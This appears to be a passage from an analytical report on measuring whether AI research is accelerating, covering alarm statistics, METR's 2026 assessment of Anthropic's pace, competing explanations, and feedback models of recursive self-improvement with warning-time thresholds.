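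Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall on three measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for any one shape.

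A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, but also notes that only about a year of data predates reasoning models. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

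The choice between a jump and a steeper slope matters for any forecast. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the older line rises by 6 points a year and the newer one by 14. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the newer line was already 4.7 points above the older one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

Suppose only one of these two changes had happened. After six months, a jump of 4.7 points followed by the old pace would give a total gain of 7.7 points, and a switch to the faster pace without a jump would give 7, so the two would be very hard to tell apart. After two years, the gains would be 16.7 and 28 points. An alarm can go off promptly for either change, but it takes longer to find out which one happened, and only the change of pace means that research is continuing to produce faster progress.

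### One model above the trend

The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised this question too. On Anthropic's index, it seemed to represent about six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argued that one model should barely change the estimated trend, since it might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on Epoch's index. The next two record-setting models were above the trend by only 1.6 and 0.5 points, well within the usual scatter.

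Claude Fable 5.2 was a larger surprise. Epoch's trend, fitted to models up to June, gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the very top of this range. If the trend had not changed, a new record-setter would score that high about one time in 20.

But people look at every new record. With seven records a year, the chance that at least one lands that high by luck is about 30%, if their deviations from the trend are independent. Bogaart and colleagues also describe Fable's score as just one data point.

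Choosing the period after seeing the data also makes the evidence look stronger. In the 157 days up to Fable 5.2's release, the record rose by 12.3 points, a rate of nearly 29 points a year, which looks like twice the trend. It rose almost as much, by 11.4 points, in the 157 days up to 23 April 2026, then moved back towards the trend line over the following months. Both periods exaggerate the pace because they begin just before one release and end on another.

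Internal data gave METR a stronger case. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in the period since October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 according to Mowshowitz. That is good evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that its pace has doubled. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold of a doubling. Whether an alarm should go off depends on whether the rule uses the central estimate or requires the whole interval to lie above the threshold. If the rule doesn't specify which, whoever interprets it has to decide.

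### How much to believe an alarm

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how likely an acceleration was before the alarm. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that one has begun. Suppose also that the alarm detects 90% of real accelerations and goes off in 38% of cases where there is none, which is the average false alarm rate in Ho and colleagues' simulation. If the alarm goes off, the chance that an acceleration has begun is then about 37%.

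In 100 such situations, 20 involve a real acceleration, and the alarm goes off in 18 of them. It also goes off in about 30 of the 80 without one. Only 18 of the 48 alarms are correct, so the probability of an acceleration after an alarm is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 37%

Even when a rule detects nine out of ten accelerations, each alarm is therefore still more likely to be false than correct. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability of an acceleration from 20% to about 4%.

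Reducing false alarms helps far more than detecting the few accelerations that are still missed. A perfect detection rate would raise the 37% only to 40%. A false-alarm rate of 14%, the lowest in the simulation, would raise the figure to 62%, and a rate of 5% would raise it to 82%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. An alarm divides the odds against an acceleration by the ratio of its detection rate to its false-alarm rate, which is the inverse of Kaminsky and Reinhart's noise-to-signal ratio. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.38, or about 2.4, so the odds against fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would divide them again and raise the probability of an acceleration to 58%. An alarm from another index built on many of the same benchmarks would change the odds much less.

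The starting probability is a judgement, and people disagree about it. The alarm multiplies the odds by about 2.3 whatever the starting probability, so it would raise 5% to 11% and 50% to 70%.

### When to act

Even a probability of 37% can justify a response if missing an acceleration would be much worse than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability of an acceleration, C_false the cost of responding when there is none, and C_miss the extra loss from failing to respond when there is one. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false from false alarms, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Responding is better when

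p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm cause equal losses, the threshold is 50%. If a miss causes four times the loss of a false alarm, the threshold falls to 20%. The loss from a miss, C_miss, includes only the harm that the response would prevent, so a response that doesn't work is never justified, however bad the acceleration would be.

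Each possible response therefore needs its own threshold, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Response | Cost if there is no acceleration | Loss prevented if there is one | Respond above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for more data | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Send in outside inspectors | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Halt a training run | 100 | 100 | 50% |

At a probability of 37%, the request for data and the inspection are worthwhile, but the halt is not. If the alarm does not go off and the probability falls to 4%, none of the three is worthwhile. A noisy alarm can therefore justify starting an investigation without coming close to justifying a halt to a company's work.

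The consequences of false and late alarms can also determine how sensitive the alarm should be. If an alarm leads to a request for data, a cumulative-sum rule with a threshold *h* of 2 is suitable, because a false alarm every ten years would waste little. If it leads to a halt, an *h* of 4 makes more sense for detecting a doubling, because the higher threshold delays the alarm by only about three months. For a smaller acceleration the delay would be a year, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the extra year could do.

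## Finding the cause of an acceleration: the Anthropic assessment of 2026

An alarm can show that a series has risen without showing why. Reported cases of a disease rise when more people catch it, but also when more people get tested. Suppose a city tests 1,000 people one week and finds 100 infections, then tests 2,000 the next week and finds 200. Cases have doubled, but test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, is still 10%, so the extra testing could explain the whole increase. If 300 of the 2,000 people had tested positive, positivity would have risen to 15%, which extra testing alone could hardly explain.

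Positivity can also mislead, because the mix of people who take tests changes. If many healthy travellers suddenly need a test to board a plane, positivity can fall while infections rise. The most reliable remedy is to test people chosen at random, as Britain's Office for National Statistics did by randomly selecting households during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Economists often look for a second variable that the possible causes affect in opposite ways. If a country produces more steel, either customers want more of it or mills have found cheaper ways to make it. Higher demand raises the price and cheaper production lowers it, so the price helps show which change mattered more. Economists also subtract the causes they can measure. If output grows by 5%, and extra workers and machines account for 3 points of that, the other 2 must come from something else, which the subtraction can't identify.

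METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to find the cause of an acceleration in AI research. It estimates how much Anthropic's progress has sped up and how much of that speed-up is due to AI.

### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes a list from the assessment that also includes separate figures for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and for reinforcement learning, in which it learns by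 trial and error.

Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it had expected.

The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Brinsa quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check,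 but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between work on capabilities and work on safety.

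Anthropic had a lot at stake in the result. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) point out that the company was about to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on the industry to slow down.

### The estimates and what their ranges leave out

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. The table shows this judgement and the main estimates from AECI, Anthropic's capability index, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them:

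| Estimate | Acceleration factor | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| Alternative AECI analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed |
| AECI with all developers' models included | 1.4 | No range given |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | Benchmarks and the redacted evidence, weighed by judgement |

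The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in the models' scores, but not for the choice of models or the method of turning benchmark results into an index. The alternative analyses change some of those choices, and METR found that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well. Their range shows how far the central estimate moved. It is not a 95% interval, because it leaves out the error in each estimate.

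The acceleration factor depends on the earlier pace as much as on the recent one. In a discussion of METR's graph, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 index points a year. A factor of 1.9 then implies an earlier pace of about 15 points. If Anthropic's true earlier pace had been 21 points, the same recent trend would give a factor of only 1.4.

METR offered one explanation for the 1.4 in the table based on this kind of error, which is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than AECI indicates. The other explanation was that competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. In that case, including their models could distort the comparison, and 1.9 might be the better figure.

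The overall judgement draws on more than AECI, which is a reason to give it some weight, but outsiders can't tell how much the hidden evidence contributed. The METR team wasn't unanimous. None of the ranges accounts for a possible difference between progress on well-specified tasks and progress on the open-ended work that matters most in research.

### How much AI contributed

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster.

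If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast as it would be without AI. As Cotra summarises Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI. A doubled pace is enough if AI only has to be the main cause, but 1.67 falls short if AI has to account for the whole doubling. The pace may also be less than twice the fastest sustained rate, because METR's comparison period may have been an unusually slow one for Anthropic.

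METR's account of the causes implies that they changed during the year. If progress has followed a straight line since October 2025, the other factors must have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, since a burst of hiring or a new training method might give only a temporary boost, but it would be somewhat coincidental. Alternatively, progress may not have followed a straight line. Dprkay hypothesizes that it was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace. The scores are too noisy to rule this out.

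In interviews, researchers gave different explanations for the acceleration. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

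### One break per company

After METR published its assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread on LessWrong. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. According to nostalgebraist, this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which led the industry at the time. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Their acceleration was about the same size and is visible even in the public index.

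Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. If reasoning had doubled the pace of progress in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the industry's best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before the two changes, and nostalgebraist points out that they are not. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's break, because the assistants were too weak at the time. Anthropic's break might then come from the same change in training, made a year later.

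Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, which supports part of this argument. The finding shows that a lasting increase in pace could follow a change in training, so a year of fast progress at Anthropic is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research.

A possible objection is that Epoch's best-fitting break for the industry was in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. But that analysis forced the old and new trend lines to meet. The separate lines that Epoch fitted later are 4.7 points apart in September 2024, and the gap shrinks by 8 points per year going back in time, so they cross in about February 2024. Forcing the lines to meet can therefore make a jump in September look like a change in slope in the spring.

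The same reasoning makes Anthropic's date harder to explain. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break in METR's analysis. Nostalgebraist's explanation works only if Anthropic greatly expanded its reinforcement learning later that year. METR's finding about training compute does not rule that out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total.

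The two accounts also overlap, since METR already thinks non-AI factors were important in late 2025, and reinforcement learning could be one of them. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about why progress was still fast a year later. METR's reasons for crediting AI are largely redacted, so its public evidence does little to rebut nostalgebraist's account. The public index shows no second break at OpenAI, which is some evidence against METR's view because OpenAI's researchers also had good coding agents by then. But the index leaves out unreleased models, which made a noticeable difference in Anthropic's case.

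### A single jump

Anthropic may instead have improved sharply once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier of larger models. If Anthropic used much more computing power than its trend implied, later models might fall back towards a slower pace.

METR had two reasons to doubt this. Its finding about training compute is evidence against an unusually large investment, although it is unclear whether the finding covers one large model as well as the long-run trend. The unreleased models are stronger evidence because they moved further above the old trend line, when a single jump should have left them a fixed distance above it.

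A jump and a faster pace could both have happened. Dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found a good fit if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model gave 1.69. Either figure would lower METR's estimate but still leave an acceleration. However, a curve with both a jump and a change of pace can fit noise more easily, and there are few AI models to fit it to.

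Dprkay still finds it hard to believe there was no jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. If better algorithms explained the difference, Anthropic should have been able to use them in Opus too, unless it trained Opus with much less computing power.

### More computing power for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, separate from the power used to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% figure overstates AI's contribution because it omits this computing power. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them.

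Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its computing power for experiments, research becomes twice as fast. Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents gives AI 55% and computing power 45%. AI's share of the acceleration is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

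There are other reasonable ways to divide the increase. Doubling labour alone would make research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling computing power alone would make it 1.37 times as fast. AI therefore accounts for 46% of the increase if one counts its effect first, but 63% if one counts it after the effect of computing power. And if the company bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it useful, one could say that AI caused the whole increase. Epidemiologists would face the same difficulty if an outbreak led more people to take tests, because some of the recorded cases would be found through extra testing that the outbreak itself had caused.

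The choice should depend on the question. Someone deciding whether to limit computing power needs to know how fast research would be without the extra chips, which is why Tadepalli thinks the result strengthens the case for such limits. Judging how useful AI has become to researchers requires measuring its effect with computing power held constant.

Tadepalli's argument infers Anthropic's behavior from a company's likely incentives, without records of what Anthropic did. Extra chips are expensive and often scarce, and moving them from customers or from training leaves less computing power for those uses. If Anthropic could expand its experiments only slightly, AI would again account for most of the acceleration.

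### Data that could separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions, which internal records could test:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Further speed-ups some months after staff receive each much better model | Dates of internal access, and progress in each part of training |
| Late arrival of reasoning training | One lasting bend soon after Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning | Monthly computing power for reinforcement learning |
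| One unusually large model | A jump, then the old pace | Training compute for each model |
| More experiments | Faster progress, with about the same gain per experiment | Monthly computing power for experiments |
| Hiring | Most improvement in the teams that grew | Staff numbers and results by team |

Progress in pretraining would be especially informative. If Anthropic's pretraining methods began improving faster at the same time as its reinforcement learning, the late arrival of reasoning training would be a poor explanation, while AI assistance could account for both. METR received data on both kinds of training and the computing power each used, so it may already know whether this happened.

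Anthropic has proposed publishing some of the relevant figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations ongoing access. Outsiders would also need figures from before October 2025 for comparison.

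Even complete records would leave some doubt about the cause, because AI use, hiring and computing power may all have grown together. Random assignment can isolate the effect of AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

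Everyone had AI and the same task, so nobody could hold tasks back as developers did in METR's earlier trials. But the 1.8 is only the gain between two models, on a single task where success is easy to score. A company could learn more about real research by giving each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the other teams. That would still not measure the company's overall pace, because teams share their results and all contribute to the same model.

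### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates that speedup in three steps.

The calculation starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. AI speeds up the algorithms but not the growth in training compute, so the algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If they normally account for a share *s* of progress, their pace must rise by a factor of

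1 + 1/s

This gives 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if *s* is two thirds. Cotra considers a factor of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so research speed is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power stays on its old trend, labour must increase by the square of the required factor, or 4 to 9 times. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour would give about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

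Finally, faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so it takes ever more labour to keep up the new pace. Suppose that steady progress used to require research effort (labour and computing power combined) to grow by 20% a year. If algorithms now improve three times as fast, half a year of research uses up 18 months' worth of easy ideas, and effort has to be 1.2 times what it would otherwise have been. Since labour counts only by its square root, it must be multiplied by a further 1.2², or 1.44, which raises the required factor from 9 to about 13. The same calculation for algorithms that improve twice as fast raises the factor from 4 to about 5. Cotra's own estimate of the speed-up needed today is perhaps 10, with wide uncertainty.

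Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and meetings all sped up equally. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

The result depends heavily on the acceleration factor and on how much computing power goes into experiments. The next table shows results without the last step, assuming that better algorithms normally account for half of progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up. The last column uses Tadepalli's assumption that computing power for experiments grows in line with AI's boost to labour.

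| Acceleration factor | Labour speed-up, computing power on its old path | Labour speed-up, computing power grows too |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 |

METR would not be surprised by any acceleration factor from 1.3 to 3, so its assessment is compatible with almost any labour speed-up, from modest to enormous. If Anthropic expanded its experiments as Tadepalli expects, even doubling the pace of progress would require only a threefold labour speed-up, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra's calculation is therefore more useful for showing that uplift must exceed the acceleration factor than for measuring the uplift.

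### The staff poll

Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 agrees surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to show how much faster Anthropic's most capable internal model made them at their own work. According to Brinsa, the average answer in October was about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

An average can differ greatly from the typical answer. If nine people report a fourfold gain and one reports an 84-fold gain, the average is 12. The people who use AI most may also be the most likely to respond. If respondents overestimated AI's effect as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be about 8, which would still be remarkable.

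The respondents may also have been thinking of the tasks they use AI for, while Cotra's 10 refers to all research work. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold overall uplift requires AI to speed up at least 11/12, or 92%, of the work. A researcher who spent four hours of a 40-hour week on meetings and decisions without help from AI could never become more than ten times as fast. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, which suggests that people still do a good deal of slow work.

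Earlier estimates were much lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a literal fourfold gain as very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic valued its AI as highly as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. Kwa's estimate, based on the growth in Anthropic's code, was a factor of about 2.5.

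Cotra's first two steps can also be applied in reverse to Kwa's figure. With Greenblatt's exponent and no extra computing power, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithms improve about 1.66 times as fast. If algorithms account for half to two thirds of progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. That is well below METR's central estimate, but it matches the factor METR obtained when it included other developers' models. Kwa also used data from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's researchers had better models by October.

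## Feedback strength, warning time and response thresholds

METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled within a year. The pace might stay at that level, or the faster progress might produce better AI researchers, which would raise it again. The stronger this feedback is, the less time there is to respond after an alarm. Epidemiologists have a standard measure of how strongly an outbreak feeds on itself, and several researchers have proposed similar measures for AI.

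### The reproduction number

The reproduction number R_t is the average number of people each infected person infects under the conditions at time *t*. Epidemiologists can rarely see who infected whom. They estimate R_t from the number of new infections and the generation interval, which is the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes:

R_t = I_t / Σ_s w_s I_(t−s)

Here I_t is the number of new infections in period *t*, and w_s is the share of transmission that happens *s* periods after someone is infected. Suppose a town has 100, 120 and 150 new infections in three successive weeks and 180 this week. If half of transmission happens one week after infection, 30% after two weeks and 20% after three, the sum is 75 + 36 + 20 = 131, and R_t is 180/131, or about 1.4.

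The estimate depends on the generation interval. If all transmission happened after exactly one week, the same counts would give 180/150, or 1.2. Missing cases matter less if the health agency always misses the same share, because that share cancels out. But late reports make this week's count too low, so the newest estimate of R_t is too low as well.

The critical value is 1 because each generation of infections is then the same size as the one before. If R_t is 1.2, a generation of 100 infections leads to one of about 620 ten generations later, and if it is 0.8, to one of about 11. An outbreak grows exponentially while R_t stays constant above 1, but this can't last long because fewer and fewer people remain susceptible. If each infected person would infect two others in a population without immunity, R_t falls to 1 once half the population is immune.

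### Feedback in AI research

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines what would happen if AI did all AI research with a fixed supply of chips. Its parameter *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research put into software doubles. Software of twice the quality gets twice as much useful thinking out of the same chips.

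Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers because ideas get harder to find. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If the intervals kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so some limit would have to stop the process before then.

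Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. If the first takes 30 days and *r* is 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

The critical value of 1 means different things for *r* and R_t. An outbreak with R_t below 1 dies out, but AI with *r* below 1 keeps improving, though each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is exactly 1, software improves exponentially, like an outbreak with a constant R_t above 1. When *r* is above 1, the growth rate itself rises until it meets a limit, such as the most that any software could get out of the available chips.

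Software could still improve quickly in a fizzle. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, it would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought very roughly compares this with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which comes from new chips and higher spending as well as better software.

The parameter *r* also has no counterpart to the generation interval, which here would be the time needed to go round the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if this time shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took three months, there would be only four generations a year. Growth might still be faster than exponential, but it would not explode within months as the equations with *r* above 1 predict.

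Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number that more closely resembles R_t:

R_AI = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose one extra point of capability could make research 6% more productive, half of that benefit reaches the next model, and each point makes further progress 4% harder. R_AI is then 0.5 × 6/4, or 0.75, which is below 1, so the effect of the extra point fades over successive models.

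In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R_AI. A fast pace is therefore not evidence of self-sustaining feedback, and R_AI can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. However much research a company does, the effect of an extra capability gain can't grow faster than ln(R_AI)/τ, where τ is the delay between the gain and the better model it helps produce. With R_AI at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least ten months to double. An outbreak with a fixed generation interval follows the same formula.

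Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and learning from the other adds 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Two towns with many commuters between them can sustain an outbreak in the same way. A warning system that examined each company separately would miss this combined effect.

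### How strong the feedback is

Forethought collects estimates of *r* from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure, 4, is especially rough. It is the typical algorithm's yearly efficiency gain of 28% divided by the yearly growth of about 7% in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

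These figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. Adding them raised Eth and Davidson's estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4. But all this progress happened while computing power was growing, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. For a fixed supply of chips, their best guess fell to between 0.5 and 2, with the critical value near the middle of that range.

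The main disagreement is over how much a shortage of chips would slow automated research. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Sceptics can answer that some algorithms show their value only at large scale, and that researchers already found the easy ideas at each scale when it first became available.

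In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether the feedback in today's partly automated research is strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. In their rough calibration, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, but the next doubling needs twice as much research effort. To sustain an acceleration, each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive, since 4.5 such increases roughly double productivity. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, which is too little, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

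The 15% requirement assumes that the return to research, which plays the same role as *r*, is 1. If the return were 2, the top of Forethought's range, the requirement would fall to less than 8%, and the existing 9% would be enough. If it were 0.5, the requirement would be about 31%. So even if the 9% is right, whether it is enough depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is uncertain.

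Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, concluding that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in AI output bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps ever better AI, just to maintain the current pace. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September. METR's finding six weeks later weakens this last argument only slightly, because a doubled pace could level off.

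Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration that had already begun. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45%, and even eliminating the process would only halve it. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. Some of the easier improvements are also limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

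However, both *r* and the 15% threshold leave out the money that better AI brings in. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it, since higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. The infinite growth is a property of the equations, but the result shows how modest automation elsewhere could strengthen the feedback.

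The evidence suggests that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, but is too weak to show how far below the critical value it was. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill took a similar view in a July 2026 research note for METR. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much time a warning leaves

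Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets a danger level and a warning level. The danger level is software progress at three times its 2020–23 pace. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year at the old pace, it would fall to an eighth every year at the danger level. Davidson thinks reaching this level would require AI to automate more than three quarters of research tasks. The warning level is twice the 2020–23 pace, and he thinks a company that reaches it should pause unless it has strong protections in place.

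If the pace doubles every *D* months, the time between the two levels is

D × log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 D

The warning time is seven months if the pace doubles every 12 months, and 2.3 months if it doubles every four. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and was published a week later. A similar delay of about three months would leave four months to respond in the slower case. In the faster case, the pace would pass the danger level before the warning was published.

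The feedback parameter *r* gives an idea of which case is more realistic. Suppose that software used to double every six months, and that AI now does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. The pace then goes from twice to three times its old value in

1.44 / (1 − 1/r) months

(The 1.44 is the difference between a doubling time of three months and one of two, divided by ln 2.) The result is 8.7 months if *r* is 1.2, 5.0 months if 1.4 and 2.9 months if 2. If *r* is 1 or less, the pace never climbs from two to three in this way, but it still could if AI took over more of the remaining human work or the company bought more chips.

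Averaging uses up even more of the time. To avoid reacting to a fluke, Davidson would normally set off the warning only after a company had made three years' worth of progress in 18 months. That is an average, and when the pace is rising, the current pace is always above the recent average. If AI is very likely to be the cause, Davidson accepts one year's worth of progress in six months. The following table shows when each rule would go off if the pace had been steady and then began to double at regular intervals:

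| Rule | Pace doubles every 12 months | Pace doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace reaches twice the old one | 7.0 months before danger | 2.3 months before |
| The same, with a three-month delay | 4.0 months before | 0.7 months after |
| One year's progress in six months | 4.1 months before | 0.4 months after |
| Three years' progress in 18 months | 1.2 months after | 3.9 months after |

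The 18-month rule would therefore trigger too late in both cases, because the pace would already be 3.2 times its old level in the slower case and 5.9 times in the faster one. The six-month rule does better, but it needs good evidence about the cause, and METR could provide that evidence only with months of access.

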